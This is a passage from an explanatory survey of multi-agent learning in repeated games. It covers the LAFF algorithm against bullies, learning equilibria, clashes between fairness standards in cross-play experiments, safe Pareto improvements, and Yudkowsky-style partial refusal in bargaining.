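The proof has to rule out staying with the wrong expert and abandoning the right one. LAFF stays with an expert only if the payoffs are close to the target, so if the target is higher than the benchmark for that opponent, LAFF is doing well enough even with the wrong expert. The right expert earns close to the benchmark, which is at least as high as the target, so it will very probably pass the test. Similar reasoning shows that the checks for exploitation rarely raise a false alarm.

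Against an exploiter, the checks very probably succeed within half of the first H rounds, which leaves most of the game for refusal. Over τ rounds, an opponent facing Egalitarian Leader can then earn at most

f τ + 3√(½ τ log(T/δ)) + K′ + 1

with high probability, where K′ is the number of rounds of punishment. The excess over f averages about 0.02 a round when τ and T are both 200,000 and δ is 0.05. An opponent can do no better than this against Bully Leader, whose terms are at least as favourable to LAFF.

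The proof requires a bounded-memory opponent to play every action with positive probability in every situation, so it doesn't cover a driver who never swerves or an exact copycat. In experiments, LAFF did well against one opponent that breaks this condition, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

### The tournament

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games from six families, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds each. The other algorithms were S++, Manipulator, Bully, Q-learning, the forgiving tit-for-tat, the reinforcement learner M-Qubed, and fictitious play, which best-responds to how often the opponent has used each action. The next table shows the average payoffs when Bully was the first player.

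| Second player | Bully's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| S++ | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Manipulator | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Bully earned almost as much against S++ and Manipulator as it did against Q-learning. Against Bully, LAFF earned 0.14 less than Q-learning did, but Bully earned 0.30 less against LAFF than against Q-learning. When LAFF was the first player, it averaged 0.55 and Bully averaged 0.61. These averages include the four games in which a bully's best outcome is also the egalitarian one, so LAFF had no unfair demand to refuse in them.

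LAFF's refusal changes which algorithm a user should choose. Against LAFF, a first player gets 0.61 with Bully and 0.77 with LAFF. When both players use LAFF, the second player gets 0.74. Against Q-learning, a first player gets 0.91 with Bully and 0.90 with LAFF, so LAFF exploits unconditional followers almost as fully as Bully does.

A learning equilibrium is a pair of learning algorithms such that neither user would gain by switching to another algorithm. Among these eight algorithms, two copies of LAFF form a learning equilibrium. The first user would get 0.76 instead of 0.77 by switching to M-Qubed, and the second would get 0.72 instead of 0.74. These margins are small, so a stronger algorithm could easily make switching worthwhile.

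Bully paired with Q-learning is also a learning equilibrium, whichever is the first player. The two payoffs are unequal, but they add up to 1.54 when Bully is first and 1.53 when Q-learning is, compared with 1.51 for two copies of LAFF. Each user would rather be the one with Bully, though, and if both choose it, they get less than half each. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that users may find it easier to coordinate on LAFF, because then they don't have to settle who leads.

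They also simulated a population in which successful algorithms spread. On average over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over completely. The result depends partly on how they measured success. They defined an algorithm's fitness as the lower of its average payoffs as first and as second player, because users don't know in advance which position they will be in. This measure favours algorithms that do reasonably well in either position.

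LAFF and Manipulator started about even. Across all eight opponents in the tournament, both averaged 0.76 as first player and 0.72 as second, rounded to two decimal places. LAFF gained its advantage later, as the easily exploited algorithms became rarer and more encounters were with LAFF itself.

In most games, LAFF's regret levelled off and Bully's kept growing, as the theorem predicts. But in three games, LAFF's regret grew linearly against Q-learning and the forgiving tit-for-tat, two opponents it should handle well. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that the settings of LAFF's tests caused this. The right allowance B(τ) depends on quantities unavailable to LAFF, so they tuned it on four other games.

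### Mistaken punishment and long horizons

A player can receive a low payoff without being exploited. Suppose the other driver in Chicken decides each round by tossing a private coin. LAFF's best response is to go straight, which earns it 0.5 and leaves the other driver with 0.125. But 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.625, so LAFF classifies the other driver as an exploiter and follows the public coin as punishment. This lowers LAFF's own payoff to about 0.44 and raises the other driver's to the same figure.

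DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge the problem. Punishing is strategically necessary only if the opponent profits from its behaviour, since nobody has a reason to choose a strategy that hurts both sides. A lower V would avoid some of these mistakes but would allow more exploitation. A fixed V can also stop LAFF from cooperating with an opponent that follows a different but reasonable standard of fairness.

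The theorem may also require very long games. With two actions each and a memory of one round, LAFF distinguishes 64 situations, because each includes recent random signals as well as recent moves. With a memory of two rounds, it distinguishes 1,024. The margin η is small only if H, the number of rounds between tests, is large compared with S²A, ignoring constants and a logarithm. S²A is 8,192 for the shorter memory but about 2.1 million for the longer one, which is more than ten times the length of the experiments.

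LAFF also requires both agents' payoffs to be known. Tossou and colleagues' algorithm learns the payoffs as it plays and comes close to the egalitarian outcome against a copy of itself, but it isn't guaranteed to cooperate with other algorithms.

### Why no algorithm can adapt to everyone

Restricting the opponents is unavoidable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect, but the best response to one that cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever, is to cooperate. The agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, after which the second opponent will never cooperate again. Crandall gives a more extreme example, in which the opponent cooperates for 100 rounds and then keeps cooperating only if the agent's 100 moves matched a secret sequence. An agent that happened to play the sequence could then defect profitably forever,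 but no learner can discover the sequence in time.

Such opponents are unforgiving, but a learner is not assured of better results even against opponents that always give a second chance, as Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. They consider open-ended partners, against whom the long-run payoff of sticking to any one of a given set of strategies from now on does not depend on what happened before, so a mistake never does permanent damage.

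Even so, some open-ended partner defeats every learning algorithm. The proof uses a game in which both agents choose one of N actions and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm, there is a partner against which the learner's average payoff falls short of the best single action by at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − d]²

where d can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten. The partner achieves this by taking longer and longer to settle down after the learner commits to an action. The learner can never tell whether an action is bad or whether it has simply not waited long enough.

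Ordinary learners can be slow in a similar way. If a learner has played one action for n rounds and then switches to another, a partner using fictitious play may take about n rounds to respond. LAFF's definition of a follower allows for this delay, because the regret it permits includes a term proportional to T₀, the round in which the other agent settled on a strategy. The definition still imposes a limit, and Loftin and Oliehoek's result shows that some limit is necessary.

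### Measuring regret when opponents react

A benchmark that holds the opponent's moves fixed, such as the best single action in hindsight, can discourage cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a measure called repeated policy regret. This compares the agent's payoff with the most it could have earned by following another strategy from the start, given that the opponent responds to the history of play.

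The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players average 0.6 each. Their regret is linear by the usual measure, but their average repeated policy regret goes to zero. Two learners that keep the usual regret low end up defecting and get 0.2 each.

Loftin and Oliehoek's result means that no algorithm can keep this regret low against every opponent. Liu and colleagues show that, for low regret to be possible, the alternative strategies in the comparison must not change too fast, and both they and the opponents must have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because a player can encode older information in its own moves. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially.

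They give algorithms that keep this regret, or a simplified version of it, low under further conditions. One approach requires opponents to change slowly. Another covers only changes of strategy in a single round, which makes the calculation much easier. In experiments, minimizing these forms of regret led to more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt.

Taking the opponent's reactions into account helps an agent learn to cooperate with a responsive partner, but it gives no reason to refuse a bully, so it does not replace a fairness threshold. An agent that always swerves for a driver who never does has no regret even by the new measure, because that driver ignores history.

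### Punishing departures from an agreed rule

An agent could instead use learning tit-for-tat, which Clifton and Riché (2020) proposed in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. The agent learns to maximize some measure of total welfare and punishes the other agent if it appears to be doing anything else. If both users adopt this method, they can form a learning equilibrium that is also good for them jointly.

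Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to standard learning rules in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*. They measured the incentive to abandon a rule as the most an agent could earn by switching to any other algorithm, divided by what it earns if both agents keep to the rule. This ratio has no upper limit across games for fictitious play or for regret matching, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much the agent regrets not having played it.

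Their remedy has two phases. The agents first explore until both know all the payoffs, then play by the agreed rule. If one agent deviates in either phase, the other switches permanently to a strategy meant to hold down the deviator's payoff. As long as that payoff is no higher than what the deviator would have earned by complying, neither agent gains by deviating. Unlike the guarantee for LAFF, this one covers every possible deviation, but it requires each agent to see the other's actions and payoffs. Without that information, there are games in which no algorithm keeps the ratio below any fixed limit.

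A rule that nobody wants to abandon may still produce a poor outcome, but in Chicken a driver can do better by abandoning fictitious play. If both drivers start with the same move and break ties in the same way, they always act alike. Each goes straight whenever the other has swerved in more than a third of past rounds, so in the long run they swerve together a third of the time and crash otherwise. Each averages about 0.17. A driver who abandoned the rule could guarantee itself 0.25 by always swerving, whatever the other driver did.

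LAFF accepts an opponent that learns by any method, as long as LAFF can get a high enough payoff, whereas Bajaj and colleagues' agents would punish a copycat forever, however fair its offer, because it does not follow the agreed procedure.

### More than two players

LAFF's guarantees are for two players, and some of the reasoning behind them fails with three. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which n players divide a fixed total C, so the natural fair share is C/n. In one example, three players vote. If all three choose the same option, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the third player loses 1.

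An equal share here is an average of 0. If the other two players always vote the same way but choose which way by a coin toss that the third player can't see, the third player will be in the minority half the time and lose 0.5 a round on average, whatever it does. Ge and colleagues prove that opponents can prevent an equal share in some games even without coordinating, if they use different strategies. They can also prevent it if they all use the same strategy but change it adversarially from round to round. A learner can get an equal share when all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to model them.

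Protecting a group of learners from a leader is also computationally difficult. Collina and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm that prevented joint manipulation in every game could be used to approximate Nash equilibria efficiently in two-player games, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

A fairness threshold would not help the outvoted player. LAFF can deter a bully because the bully loses more from a crash than LAFF does. But when the players divide a fixed total, whatever one gives up goes to the others, so the two in the majority lose nothing if the third refuses to accept less.

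## When agents hold different standards of fairness

An agent that uses a threshold to guard against bullies may also reject an opponent that wants only what it thinks is fair. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, a Row player that follows the Nash rule holds out for a payoff of 3, while an egalitarian Column player holds out for 2. Each proposes an outcome that is fair by its own standard but gives the proposer too much and the other player too little by the other's standard. Both see exploitation and refuse, so they get nothing.

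*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness among the main obstacles to cooperation between learning agents. Even a small difference can be enough to prevent cooperation. In the version of the game where matching on Bach gives Row a payoff of 6, Column's shares under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ by only about 0.18, yet two agents that each hold firm on a different rule lose everything.

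### Games with one fair outcome and games with several

Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement. It arises when people train agents separately to maximise incompatible welfare functions. A welfare function scores outcomes, for example by the sum or product of the payoffs, and the highest-scoring outcome is the fairest by the corresponding standard.

Normative disagreement cannot arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because all four rules described earlier select mutual cooperation. It is also avoidable in symmetric games. If the two good outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the agents can toss a coin that both can see and expect 2.5 each, which is acceptable under any impartial standard. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) proved in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* that an algorithm that learns to play tit-for-tat forms a learning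 equilibrium with itself in repeated symmetric games. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) and (2, 2), symmetry no longer determines the outcome, and a user who wants a fair agent has to choose which standard of fairness it should follow.

### A tit-for-tat agent for any standard

To test how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues adapted a deep reinforcement learning version of tit-for-tat that Lerer and Peysakhovich published in 2017. Games with many situations have no single "cooperate" action, so the agent first has to learn what cooperation is.

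1. Before the agent meets any opponent, it learns a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise a chosen welfare function w. Its own half of this pair is its cooperative policy.
2. It also learns a punishment policy, which makes the other player's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, it follows the cooperative policy. It compares the reward that the other player's move brought that player with the reward the cooperative move would have brought, and it records any excess as a debit.
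4. If the debit indicates defection, it switches to the punishment policy. It simulates future play to work out how long the punishment has to last.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's version always maximised the sum of the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues allowed any welfare function and used two, the utilitarian sum and an inequity-averse function that subtracts a penalty from it:

total payoff − β × average gap between the two players' running totals

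The running totals fade over time, as in Hughes and colleagues. Without the fading, the inequity-averse agent scores 5 − 3β a round if both agents always choose Bach and 4 if both always choose Stravinsky, so it prefers Stravinsky if β is above one third.

### Cross-play in four games

Agents that train together can settle on a convention during training, which hides any disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore also used cross-play, in which separately trained agents meet for the first time. They tested the tit-for-tat agent and LOLA, an opponent-shaping algorithm that accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. LOLA maximises only its own payoff and has no welfare function.

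Two of the four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and earn 1 for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Players cooperate by leaving coins of the other's colour alone.

The other two games are bargaining problems. One is the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other is a version of the Coin Game with shared and private coins. The players can pick up a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can pick up a private coin. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total payoff. Under a standard that also includes equality, the player who gains less from the shared coins can sometimes take a private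 coin.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly when the agents had the same fairness standard and sharply when they had different ones. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky over 40 training runs, with Row's payoff first.

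| Agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Both LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |

LOLA lost about half its payoff even though nobody had given it a standard of fairness. Pairs that trained together settled on always playing Bach, always playing Stravinsky or alternating, which happen to be the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash outcomes. Each pair did well under its own convention, but agents from different pairs had often learned different ones. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, LOLA nearly always learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so that game is a weak test of how LOLA handles disagreement.

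The zeros in the table do not depend on which agent holds which standard. A utilitarian Row picks Bach and an inequity-averse Column picks Stravinsky, so each picks the outcome it prefers for itself. If the standards are swapped, Row picks Stravinsky because it is more equal, and Column picks Bach because it has the higher total. Each then picks the outcome that is better for the other, and both still get zero.

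A fairness threshold would avoid the second of these failures. An inequity-averse Row needs a payoff of only 2 and a utilitarian Column needs only 1, and both Bach and Stravinsky meet these thresholds. An agent that checks only whether its own payoff is high enough could therefore follow the other's lead, unlike the tit-for-tat agent, whose standard prescribes a particular course of play. When each agent's standard favours that agent, however, the thresholds are 4 for Row and 2 for Column, and no outcome satisfies both.

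The bargaining Coin Game shows the same asymmetry. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from about 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible outcome under either standard. Pairs with different standards scored 0.92 when the player who gains less from the shared coins was utilitarian, and 0.12 when that player was inequity-averse. The likely reason is that a utilitarian in that position never takes the private coins that its inequity-averse partner would allow, whereas an inequity-averse player takes them and its utilitarian partner objects.

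### Punishing an honest disagreement

The tit-for-tat agent handles disagreement badly in both bargaining games, for opposite reasons. In Bach or Stravinsky, an opponent that picks the other composer earns 0, less than it would have earned by cooperating, so the agent records no debit and does not punish it. The agent has no other response, so the mismatch continues.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a player who takes a private coin to promote equality earns more at that moment than the utilitarian policy would have allowed. The agent sometimes classified this as defection and punished it, although the other player was following an impartial standard. DiGiovanni and Tewari's LAFF has a similar difficulty, since the opponent's reasons cannot be inferred from the payoffs it monitors.

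Users could prevent such clashes by agreeing on a welfare function before training. That would be easy in games this small, but Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex. Agreeing only on the word "fairness" may not be enough either, because agents may interpret it differently. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space on behalf of autonomous and human-driven vehicles. An agent with a fairness objective could take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs rather than simply giving up space.

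Agents can also share a standard of fairness that doesn't suit the task. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes language-model agents that divided resources between projects with different requirements. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a resource, and in nearly half of those rounds, another division would have been better for the pair.

### Accepting more than one standard

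Stastny and colleagues propose giving the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with a function from the set, chosen at random or by preference. If it sees that the opponent is following a different welfare function, it draws again from its set. It punishes the opponent only for behaviour that does not look like a disagreement over welfare functions.

Suppose both agents in Bach or Stravinsky accept both standards and draw each with equal probability. Each pair of draws matches half the time, so on average the agents mismatch once before they agree. They are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, so their expected payoffs after settling are 3 and 1.5. In the experiments with this game, cooperation failed only when the agents had no acceptable standard in common.

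Flexibility helped in the bargaining Coin Game too. The table gives the scores for each combination of sets.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the combination that scored 0.12, making the first agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, while making the second agent flexible raised it only to 0.69.

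The method requires each agent to know the other's payoffs and the designer to list the acceptable standards in advance. It also doesn't help agents that share a standard but disagree about the facts, such as how much an outcome is worth to each of them.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts two standards ends up with whichever one a less flexible opponent insists on. The working draft shows this with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Both agents announce which standards they accept, and if the sets overlap, they play by a standard drawn at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each follows a default policy and they fail to match.

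| | Column accepts utilitarian only | Column accepts inequity-averse only | Column accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Column accepts both standards, Row does best by accepting only the utilitarian one, which gives it 4 instead of 3. If Row accepts both, Column does best by accepting only the inequity-averse one, which gives it 2 instead of 1.5. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both agents to accept both standards. If both users act on this reasoning, their agents get nothing because they have no standard in common.

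This is Chicken again, where insisting on one's favoured standard is the equivalent of going straight. Suppose Row thinks Column will insist with probability r and otherwise accept both standards. Insisting earns Row 4(1 − r) on average, and accepting both earns 3(1 − r) + 2r, so accepting both is better for Row when r is above one third. Column's threshold is also one third.

Stastny and colleagues say that neither agent loses if one of them replaces a single standard with a set of standards that includes it. That is true when the other agent is inflexible, but in the table Row's payoff falls from 4 to 3 if Row becomes flexible when Column already is. Weighting the random draw towards an agent's own favourite does not solve the problem, because the agents then disagree about the weights.

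An agent loses nothing by being flexible when the agents' preferences don't conflict. If both outcomes in a matching game give each agent a payoff of 1, accepting either one never earns an agent less than insisting on one of them, whatever the other agent does.

It is debatable whether the flexible agent is exploited. If Row accepts both standards and ends up with 2, it has received its fair share under one of them. But adding the second standard in effect lowered its threshold from 4 to 2. Row would still refuse an outcome that no standard in its set supports, so how much it can lose depends on which standards the designer included.

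### Whether the trade-off is general

The random draws are specific to one design, but Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid the trade-off entirely. They start with two pairs of policies. Each pair is a Nash equilibrium and is optimal under a different standard. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, the utilitarian pair could always match on Bach and the inequity-averse pair could always match on Stravinsky.

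Suppose a utilitarian Row meets an inequity-averse Column. If Column could get more than 1 from this Row by holding out for Stravinsky, it would also hold out when it was supposed to play its part in the utilitarian pair, so that pair would not be an equilibrium. Column therefore gets at most 1. By the same reasoning, Row gets at most 2, its payoff under Column's standard. A Row that gave way enough for Column to get more than 1 would do better against agents with other standards but would also reward opponents for holding out. Exchanging messages does not help, because an opponent can hold out in messages too.

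Stastny and colleagues state this limit for any two conflicting standards, but their argument supports it only when each agent follows the standard that favours itself. If Row and Column each follow the standard that favours the other, the same reasoning caps their payoffs at the higher figures, 4 and 2, which rules out very little. The score of 0.92 in the bargaining Coin Game suggests that such pairs can do well.

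The limit is also only an upper bound, and agents can fall short of it. Suppose each agent follows its policy until the other departs from it once, then punishes the other forever. Each policy can still be optimal against an agent of the same kind, but when the two policies are paired, they soon lead to permanent mutual punishment. In Bach or Stravinsky, Row's most severe punishment of Column is to keep picking Bach, which a utilitarian Row does anyway.

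How much an agent gives up by being accommodating depends on the game. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that assume the opponent will best-respond and maximise one of three welfare functions: their own payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs, or the closeness of the two payoffs. In the game Tandem, an agent did worst by maximising its own payoff, whatever the other agent did. Two agents that maximised their own payoffs lost 30 each. An agent that did so against one with either of the other objectives lost 6.24, whereas two agents with those other objectives lost nothing.

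Levi and colleagues also built an algorithm, WelFuSe, that learns which welfare function gives it the highest payoff against a given opponent. In Chicken, it chose its own payoff as the welfare function against a simple learner and drove straight. Against a copy of itself, it learned to mix the other two functions and avoided the crash. But it rates every welfare function by the payoff it receives, so nothing leads it to refuse a bad deal. Against a driver who never swerves, it would learn to choose whichever function made it swerve. It also needs many episodes with the same opponent, and both agents' strategies start over in each episode.

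### Making concessions that cannot be exploited

Agents may be able to limit the damage from disagreement without becoming easier to exploit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. Its example is two assistants that must agree on a meeting time.

| Result | First assistant's payoff | Second assistant's payoff |
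|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on its favourite slot and no meeting takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each program works out what the two would do by default. If the result is inefficient, each names a set of better outcomes that it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared selection rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the default stands.

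Being willing to meet in slot 3 need not weaken either side. Slot 3 gives the other side a payoff of 1, the least it could get from any efficient outcome, so it gains nothing by holding out for that slot. The offer also has to be conditional, because a program that always listed slot 3 might get 1 from an opponent that would otherwise have agreed to the program's favourite slot, which gives it 3. Each side's program therefore adds slot 3 only against programs with which it would otherwise do worse.

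DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, players are always at least as well off in expectation if they make this kind of concession. Each then gets at least its worst efficient payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, this minimum would be 2 for Row and 1 for Column. Under Stastny and colleagues' argument, these are also the most the players can get when a utilitarian Row meets an inequity-averse Column. The minimum and maximum match here because the two standards correspond to opposite ends of the efficient range.

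The guarantee cannot be made any higher, because DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with sufficiently optimistic beliefs about each other can still fail to improve on it. It also assumes that both players know all the payoffs, that the programs can read each other's code exactly, and that each player is certain the other will not respond to a concession by demanding more. The players must also use the same selection rule. They have no conflict of interest over which one, since they can get the same outcomes under any rule by changing the sets they name.

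## Partial refusal as an answer to honest disagreement

Two agents that each hold out for a full fair share under different standards can end up with nothing. Either could prevent this by lowering its threshold, but opponents would then gain by claiming whatever standard suits them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested that an agent may accept less than what it considers its fair share, but only if the other agent also gets less than the first agent considers fair.

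### Accepting less if the other side also loses

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents can read each other's code, which lets them make binding agreements. The first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair.

| Outcome over four rounds | First agent | Second agent | First agent's view |
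|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 | Fair |
| Second agent defects once | 9 | 14 | Refuse |
| A deal that wastes some of the gains | 10 | 11 | Accept |
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 | Fallback |

The first agent refuses (9, 14), although 9 is more than 8, because agents that knew it would accept would never offer anything better.

Now suppose the second agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The 13 is only for illustration, since in this game the second agent can get at most about 12.7 when the first gets 11.) The first agent refuses this too, because accepting would reward anyone who claimed to deserve 13. But it can accept (10, 11), because the second agent gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had under the first agent's standard, and so loses a point by insisting on its own. The second agent can also accept, because the first gets 10 instead of the 11 it could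 have had under the second agent's standard. Both do better than the fallback.

To find such a deal, each agent works down a list of outcomes that starts with the one it thinks fair. Yudkowsky gives the list (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), in which the other side loses half a point for every point the agent gives up. At that rate, the first agent's list in the prisoner's dilemma is (12, 12), (11, 11.5), (10, 11), and the second agent's is (11, 13), (10.5, 12), (10, 11). The lists meet at (10, 11). If the second agent had claimed 14 and left 10 for the first, they would have met at (8, 10). Each extra point the second agent claims lowers its own payoff by one point and the first agent's by two.

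At (8, 10), the first agent gains nothing over the fallback. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well before that point if the split becomes too lopsided. He adds that an agent must account for the other side's outside opportunities. For example, selling a buyer half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price does not penalize the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

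For this method, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" rule that picks the fair outcome, because each agent's payoff scale is arbitrary and the payoffs alone don't identify (12, 12) as fair. Any of the bargaining solutions described earlier could serve as this rule.

### Refusing at random

An agent that can only accept or refuse an offer can get a similar effect by sometimes refusing. Yudkowsky later described this version in a work of fiction, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for an ultimatum game with a pie of 10. The responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to offer an equal split. If the proposer keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability below 5/7 by a slightly larger margin, so the greedier offer earns even less.

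| Proposer keeps | Acceptance probability must be below | Responder expects at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (always accepts) | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 |

A responder with a firm threshold of 5 would get nothing in the last four rows. If the proposer honestly thinks a 6 to 4 split is fair, a firm threshold destroys the whole pie, while random refusal destroys about a sixth of it on average.

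Any rule that accepts unfair offers more often than this one would make them profitable. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, but the responder accepts an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time and an offer of 1 out of 10 just 10% of the time.

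The small reduction below 5/6 matters because without it, the other agent would lose nothing by claiming more. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader had already suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80%. The second agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would get under the first agent's standard.

Samin applies the method to a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the fair payoff is 2. Against a driver committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time and still hold that driver's average below 2, because the rare crashes are so damaging. Partial refusal sacrifices little only when each refusal hurts the other side badly. With the payoffs of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0 used earlier, a bully loses much less in a crash, so the other driver can swerve just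 under 62.5% of the time and averages about 0.16, little more than the 0.125 it would get by following the coin.

The same formula can support an unfair demand. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) describes a responder who uses it to demand 8 out of 10. That responder would accept an equal split with a probability just under 2/5, so the proposer would do best to keep only 2.

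### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule in the comments on the 2013 post. Each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. If the first agent's standard is (12, 12) and the second's is (11, 13), the first gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11).

This would also end the deadlock in Bach or Stravinsky between a Row player who follows the Nash rule, which gives (3, 1.5), and a Column player who follows the egalitarian rule, which gives (2, 2). Row would get 2 and Column 1.5. The agents could average these payoffs over six rounds by both choosing Stravinsky in four, both choosing Bach in one, and deliberately choosing differently in one.

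Under Armstrong's rule, an agent's claim has no effect on its own payoff, but exaggerating it reduces the other agent's payoff. One commenter imagined agents called pirates, which care first about their own payoff and, when two options are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate would claim everything. Agents could also use the rule to make threats, since carrying them out would not reduce their own payoff.

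Yudkowsky's rule discourages this by making the claimant lose points. The table shows where the two lists meet when the first agent's standard is (12, 12) and both agents apply the same penalty. The penalty is the number of points the other side must lose for each point an agent gives up. The table treats points as if one agent could pass them to the other.

| Penalty | Second agent claims 13 | Second agent claims 14 |
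|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong) | 11, 12 | 10, 12 |
| 0.1 | 10.9, 11.9 | 9.8, 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 10, 11 | 8, 10 |

A penalty of 0.1 is enough to deter pirates, which are agents that do harm without asking for anything, and it does little harm to honest agents. Some commenters wanted no penalty at all. They argued that an agent known never to give in to blackmail does not need one, and that two agents who understand each other's code would settle on ever smaller penalties. These arguments address the worry about threats but not the one about pirates.

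Yudkowsky's own reason for a larger penalty was that some agents might accept unfair standards. Suppose a share g of the population gives in to any claim, and everyone else applies the penalty c. Claiming an extra point gains 1 from those who give in and loses c/(1 − c) with the rest, so exaggeration is worthwhile whenever g is greater than c. With no penalty, this takes only one agent who gives in, but with a penalty of 0.5 it takes more than half the population.

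Some waste may be unavoidable. Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that, under a few assumptions, any bargaining system that always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome is one that liars can exploit in some situations.

### Sets of acceptable outcomes

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turned Yudkowsky's idea into a theorem. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, which may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in every player's fair set.

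The theorem requires that, whatever the other players do, each player has at least one fair response, meaning one that leaves it unexploited. Any random mixture of fair responses must also be fair, and the set of fair responses must not jump as the other players change what they do. Formally, the fair responses must form a set-valued function with a closed graph and nonempty, convex values.

Garrabrant proved that the fair sets then always overlap and that the overlap contains a Pareto optimum. The first part follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which mathematicians also use to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The theorem guarantees a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is one of its own acceptable responses to the others. The second part follows from choosing the outcomes in the overlap that are best for player 1, then the ones among those that are best for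 player 2, and so on. No outcome in the overlap is better than the result for one player without being worse for another.

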